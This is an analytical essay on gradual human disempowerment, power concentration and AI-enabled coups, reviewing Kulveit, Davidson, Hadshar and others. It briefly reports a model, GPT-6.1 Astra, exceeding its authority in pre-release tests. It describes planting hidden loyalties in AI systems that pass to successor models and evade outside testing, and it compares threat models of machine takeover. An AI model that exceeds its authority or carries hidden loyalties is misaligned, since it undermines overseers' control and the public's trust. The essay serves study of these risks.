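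The nearest historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue and need less from taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues cite work suggesting that these governments become more independent of their citizens. However, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil had not made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took more of the revenue from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

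The history therefore supports only the fairly modest claim that a government which doesn't need its taxpayers is harder to control if its institutions were already weak. But oil states still need people as soldiers, police and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues describe a larger change, which has no precedent.

### How the need could disappear

People could lose power to AI systems without anyone planning it. A firm that required human approval for every decision would be slower than a rival that let AI systems decide, and would lose business to it. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people and nothing comparable for software. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession may not train for it, which gives employers fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.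 Governments fear falling behind other states, and some officials would welcome AI administrators and soldiers that never refuse an order.

Wages would be a poor warning of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues use a model, inspired by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task.

The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Emerson's formula for the balance of dependence shows why:

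State's advantage over citizens = citizens' dependence on the state − the state's dependence on citizens

Automation makes the state less dependent on its citizens, whose taxes and service it no longer needs. If the state also pays them an income, they become more dependent on it, because many would have nothing else to live on. Citizens would then have to rely on the state's goodwill, or on elections whose results it would have less reason to respect.

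In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are prosperous but have little say over the direction of the economy or the law. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue from theory and give no probability for either outcome.

### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI at Forethought, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He had spent a couple of days on the paper and called his notes very rough. He accepts that governments and employers would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer needed, and that most people could lose power this way, but he doubts that everybody would.

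He makes an exception for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers or users do not intend. Without misalignment, he expects the owners of capital and high officials to stay in charge. The result would be power concentration, in which a small group gains largely unchecked power over everyone else.

Wages would vanish, but somebody would still own the companies and receive the profits. Davidson also considers the possibility that AI systems earn wages and keep them. Suppose they earn a share w of all income, and the government taxes that share at a rate t and gives the proceeds to people. People then receive this share of the total:

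(1 − w) + t × w

Even if AI systems earned everything (w = 1), a tax above 50 per cent would leave people with more than half. Davidson also thinks w might be small, because companies could quickly copy a system, and competition among the copies would push their pay down towards the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save.

Davidson's argument about the state relies on how few people are involved. A small number of countries and companies lead in AI, and he estimates that dozens of people control them. If they have solved alignment, they can ask a truthful and very capable AI adviser whether their present course will lead them to lose power. They are few enough to make a deal, and since they deal with one another repeatedly, anyone who cheats can expect the others to stop cooperating. Davidson finds it hard to see concretely how the leaders of the United States and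 China and the heads of AI companies would lose control.

Davidson thinks everybody could lose power even if alignment is solved, but he guesses, without a model, that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. On that ratio, if the chance of extreme power concentration were 20 per cent, the chance of total disempowerment with aligned AI would be 2 per cent, which is not negligible for a permanent outcome. One of the paper's authors objected that a danger only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson qualified his summary.

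Davidson also suggests leaving most of the work until later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and to use AI in responding. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against relying on postponement because some opportunities close early. For example, an agreement to share power may be possible only before anybody knows who will be ahead. They also think AI is likely to compress a century of technical progress into a decade, while people and legislatures would keep working at their usual speed. If they are right, a gradual process might not leave much time.

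### Whose wishes the machines follow

Davidson's conclusion depends heavily on what counts as aligned. Kulveit replied in a comment on his post that the hypothesis does not need misaligned AI if alignment means roughly that a system does what its developer wants and approves. It would need misaligned AI only if alignment meant something far more ambitious, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. A company's AI could therefore do what the company wants while helping to remove people from the company's decisions. Davidson answered that he would worry much less about such systems than about AI that seeks power.

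An AI working for a government would also have to follow somebody's wishes, and Kulveit sees two possibilities. If it serves the institution, the president or minister nominally in charge may come to approve its proposals as a formality. If it serves one person, that person would have the means to become a dictator, and both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

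Davidson also assumes that formal owners and officeholders will keep control in practice. Kulveit's counter-example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a large say in what their customs officers collected and could spend the money. Officials still collect it in the king's name, but he has practically no say in what they collect or how it is spent. Another participant objected that English kings lost power in something more like a takeover than a gradual process, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Both are partly right. Ministers took over the business of government gradually, but only after Parliament had shown what could happen to a king who resisted it.

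Ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Somebody with a job can recover from losing her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may not, and in a fully automated economy nearly everybody would be in the pensioner's position. A respondent writing on Kulveit's behalf added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, though only private investors could share in its earlier years of growth. Another participant pointed out that such restrictions favour the people who do have access, so they are better evidence that power is becoming concentrated than that everyone is losing control.

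Kulveit's reply on culture is close to constructivism. Davidson expects people with money to keep influencing culture as its customers, even if AI systems produce all of it. Kulveit objects that culture largely forms what customers want. Sport cyclists, for example, did not want air tyres until they came to see them as a way to go faster. Davidson's view is more convincing for very basic wants, since people have a strong instinct not to die and would probably resist a culture that told them to.

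### Leaders who know the danger and still go on

The leaders Davidson describes understand their situation and can act on it. One of Davidson's coauthors described a bargain that a well-informed leader might accept, in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and then his AI takes over his domain. Once some leaders accept such terms, the others have to seek power in the short run too, or they will have none later. The coauthor also expects safe systems to perform worse than unsafe ones, so a company could know how to build aligned AI but not use it, for fear of losing to a competitor that did not align its own.

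Leaders may also become unable to check their AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect these systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, so that reviewing one would require another. Davidson, making the strongest case he can against his own view, describes a similar obstacle between countries. Before a government could trust a promise made by another country's AI, its own AI would have to inspect how that AI was trained. The other country would refuse for fear that the inspecting AI might pass on what it learned, and nobody has verified the inspector either.

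Even leaders who trust each other have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and there may be no obviously correct division. Truthful advisers help only people who choose them and listen to them, and a participant in the discussion pointed out that political leaders already regularly appoint bad advisers.

In Davidson's best case for the opposing view, about twenty companies build frontier AI, hundreds of firms adapt their models, and several blocs of countries have AI of their own. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies lose interest in selling truthful ones. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, including the belief that AI deserves to succeed humanity. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It is plausible partly because nobody in it has enough power to stop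 the process, whereas he expects that a small elite would save itself.

Recent events give some support to his view of leaders. Anthropic was able to delay a training run, and OpenAI found in tests before the public release that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority. So company heads still have some freedom and some means of checking their systems. But a six-week delay is weak evidence that a company could go without a technology for years while its competitors used it.

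### Concentration without a coup

Rose Hadshar, Davidson's colleague at Forethought, thinks a few people could gain control without a coup. She explains how in *Extreme power concentration*, which she wrote for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to reduce serious problems.

Like Kulveit, Hadshar starts from the loss of people's bargaining power. Large projects have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Their leaders have to pay them and persuade them that the project is at least acceptable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described labour as something valuable that people can sell and nobody can seize from them. A group with enough AI systems would not need to buy people's labour.

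She expects wealth and confusion to matter as much as force. Her profile gives the fictional example of a company called Apex that automates AI research in 2029. The American government, fearing China, puts all AI development under a secret nine-seat council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models forecast disaster, and the AI advisers that ordinary people consult tell them the merger serves the national interest. The president drops the proposal. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its partner could seize the council, but they already get the decisions they want.

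In the interview, Hadshar imagined that elections would continue, with parties using biased AI systems to help choose candidates, and candidates competing to offer the best state payments. Voters would be getting richer and might not object while a few people decided foreign policy and investment. This is another example of Winner's problem of the missing agenda. A researcher who interviewed the members of the Apex council would probably hear that everybody had agreed.

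Hadshar also describes a company or country that outgrows the rest of the world. If a company started with 1 per cent of world income, which is more than any company has now, and grew by 30 per cent a year while everybody else grew by 3 per cent, its income relative to theirs would rise by about 26 per cent a year. It would have half of world income after about 20 years and 99 per cent after about 40. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because over those decades competitors could copy its technology and governments could tax it or break it up.

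So far, the lead among developers has changed repeatedly, and open models have trailed by months. Hadshar's more extreme routes mostly require something new, such as AI speeding up AI research so much that one company pulls away. She gives several reasons this might not happen. The effect could be weak, or competition could keep capable models available to everyone. People who hold power today would also defend it against newcomers if they could tell what was going on, and someone planning to seize power with AI might hold back for fear that the AI would turn on them.

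### Taking power on purpose

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines deliberate seizures of power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to take part, or at least to stand aside. If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, a few people might be able to seize power without their consent.

A leader could disempower people by openly making AI systems loyal to himself. For example, a head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally instead of the law, and later use it to cancel an election.

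Secret loyalty takes more preparation. The head of an AI company could instruct the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model, which would pass it on to its successor. If the government later bought the company's systems for its army and administration, he could order those systems to act for him or to ignore certain commands. Outsiders would struggle to detect this if the company's models were much more capable than any they could use for testing.

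The remaining danger is that a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems might plan, persuade and attack computer networks better than everyone else combined. 80,000 Hours adds that a country or company with a large advantage in hacking could take over or disable another's military AI.

All of this is conjecture. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and no government has an army that can act without people. Nothing in the court's account of the dispute over Claude suggests that anybody was planning a coup. But a company and a government were already arguing over whether a machine should be able to take people's place in the mass surveillance of Americans and, through autonomous weapons, in the lethal use of force. As long as people do this work, some of them can refuse.

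### Power over people without power over events

In some respects Davidson reasons like a structural critic. Noble found Air Force officers and managers behind the machine tool, and Davidson finds shareholders and heads of government behind the AI system. But Klein and Kleinman use "structure" to mean something that every actor, even a powerful one, meets as a given. The head of an AI company may direct thousands of employees and still feel unable to let a competitor release a better model first.

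Winner had pursued this thought long before he criticised the constructivists, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), which examined the old fear that technology is out of control. His charge that the constructivists neglected influences beyond any group, the one that Brey took most seriously, continued the book's argument. Winner argued that large technical systems have requirements of their own, though machines have no will, and that people who depend on these systems gradually change their aims to fit the means they have. He called this change reverse adaptation. For example, an organisation with expensive equipment looks for new missions to justify it, and tries to influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate it.

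Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process, in which companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public attitudes that favour more automation. They cite Allan Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism, in which he argued that economic and military competition limits large-scale outcomes even if each actor can make uncompetitive choices for a while. Anthropic's six-week delay is consistent with his argument. Kulveit and colleagues also cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that competition forces states to adopt whatever works, even if it makes their people worse off.

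A person can have great power over others but little over the direction of events. Feenberg's idea of operational autonomy, a manager's freedom to make other decisions once she has met her financial target, helps explain when this is likely. If her company is far ahead, the target is easy to meet and her preferences matter a lot, the situation that worries Davidson and Hadshar. If competitors are close behind, meeting the target may leave her very little to decide, and Kulveit's description fits better. Both could happen in one industry at different times.

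The structural critics also give a reason to think that competition between AI companies can be changed. The companies compete under laws on mergers, exports and government purchasing, which people made and can revise. The signers of the July letter assumed this when they asked the government to help make a slower pace possible.

### Three outcomes compared

Much research on AI safety concerns another outcome, a takeover by AI systems themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list the conditions for it, which include capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and weak safeguards. They stress that evidence for one condition does not establish the others. The same caution applies to all three outcomes in the table.

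| | Machine takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Power concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who ends up with power | AI systems acting against people's wishes | No person in particular, as companies and states run by AI follow their own incentives | A few owners, company heads or officials |
| What must hold | Capable systems have aims of their own and the means to pursue them, and safeguards fail | AI can do most work, competitors punish restraint, and leaders cannot agree to stop | AI can do most work and obeys a few people, whom others cannot see or resist in time |
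| What evidence would show it | Models that hide their behaviour, resist correction or obtain access nobody gave them | Organisations that keep people in charge lose ground, and attempts to restore human control fail | A widening gap between the best models and those others may use, or systems loyal to individuals |
| What remedy follows | Better alignment and testing, and limits on what systems may do alone | International agreements on competition, and decisions reserved for people | Wider access, audits for hidden loyalties, and AI that obeys the law |

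A falling share of income for workers would be consistent with both gradual disempowerment and power concentration. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find out whether the people receiving the profits could change what the companies do. Similarly, a model that deceives its testers might be pursuing its own aim or following someone's secret instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money the systems spend without supervision, and how much of what people read or watch is made by AI. These measures would be useful but ambiguous because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people who delegate decisions have not permanently lost power if they can still replace the system and revise the arrangement. In 1977 Winner suggested a more direct test, epistemological Luddism, in which people deliberately disconnect a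 technology for a time to find out what they depend on and whether they can manage without it. A tax office could run for a month without its AI systems, and researchers could interview the people who objected most strongly.

### Remedies that conflict

The best-known remedy for power concentration is to spread access to capable AI, but this makes misuse harder to prevent. If many people can use a system that helps to design biological weapons, some may use it for that. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the most capable systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise only with several trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide what is safe. If the developer decides, it can restrict access for good reasons and still gain an advantage. Releasing a model's weights openly avoids that problem, but the release can't be undone if the model turns out to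 be dangerous.

A single developer would have no competitors, and so less reason to neglect safety, and it would be easier to guard than twenty. But it would also concentrate power the most, and 80,000 Hours warns that a contest to become that developer could make every participant more reckless. Spreading power among many developers may instead make disempowerment by machines more likely, since Davidson needed about twenty developers, in rival blocs, to make total disempowerment plausible. A government that breaks up a dominant company may therefore reduce the danger from the people who control AI but increase the danger from the machines, unless it also limits how the successor companies compete.

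Government control has a similar difficulty. Officials who can inspect and direct an AI company are better able to stop its managers from seizing power, but they could also more easily seize power themselves.

Davidson's proposal partly answers Kulveit's objection to state incomes. The state would tax AI once to give everybody capital, require people to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without a new decision each year, but they would still depend on the state to respect the arrangement. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, the state's highest court allowed this, and the amount has been politically contested ever since. Alaskans could at least vote on the matter, and most of them did not live on the dividend.

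Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that rules reserving decisions for people also sacrifice some of the benefits of AI, so companies would try to evade them, and countries that kept them might fall behind those that did not. They regard such rules mostly as stopgaps. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep well-aligned AI out of important decisions, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That argument depends on knowing that a system is well aligned, and with whom.

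Some measures help against more than one danger. Audits of how a company trains its models could find hidden instructions from a manager as well as aims that nobody intended. Better security makes it harder for a thief or an insider to tamper with a model. Whistleblower protections help as long as some employees know enough to report something, which is another reason to care how many people AI replaces inside the companies.

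### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

Assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards for AI, the experts placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks, along with dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. When they assumed practical safeguards, only five risks remained above 10 per cent, including power centralisation and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment.

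Competitive dynamics dropped out of this group, though the experts had given it a 16.6 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe without new safeguards. They apparently thought the harm from a race between developers would be easier to reduce than the harm from centralised power. If they are right, competition may constrain leaders less than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But the study defined competitive dynamics as a race that leads to the release of unsafe systems, which is narrower than the competition described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

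An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable but less tangible harm, such as global democratic collapse. The financial threshold is about a quarter of what four technology companies spent on capital equipment in 2025, so a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is much less alarming than a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of what the experts believed, not measured frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent. The five-year period is also short for a process that its proponents call gradual.

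The ratings cannot settle the disagreement between Davidson and Kulveit, because categories such as dangerous capabilities cover harm by malicious people as well as by misaligned systems. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable across the 24 risks, and considered the developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing them. For power centralisation, this means relying on several of the organisations most likely to gain the power.
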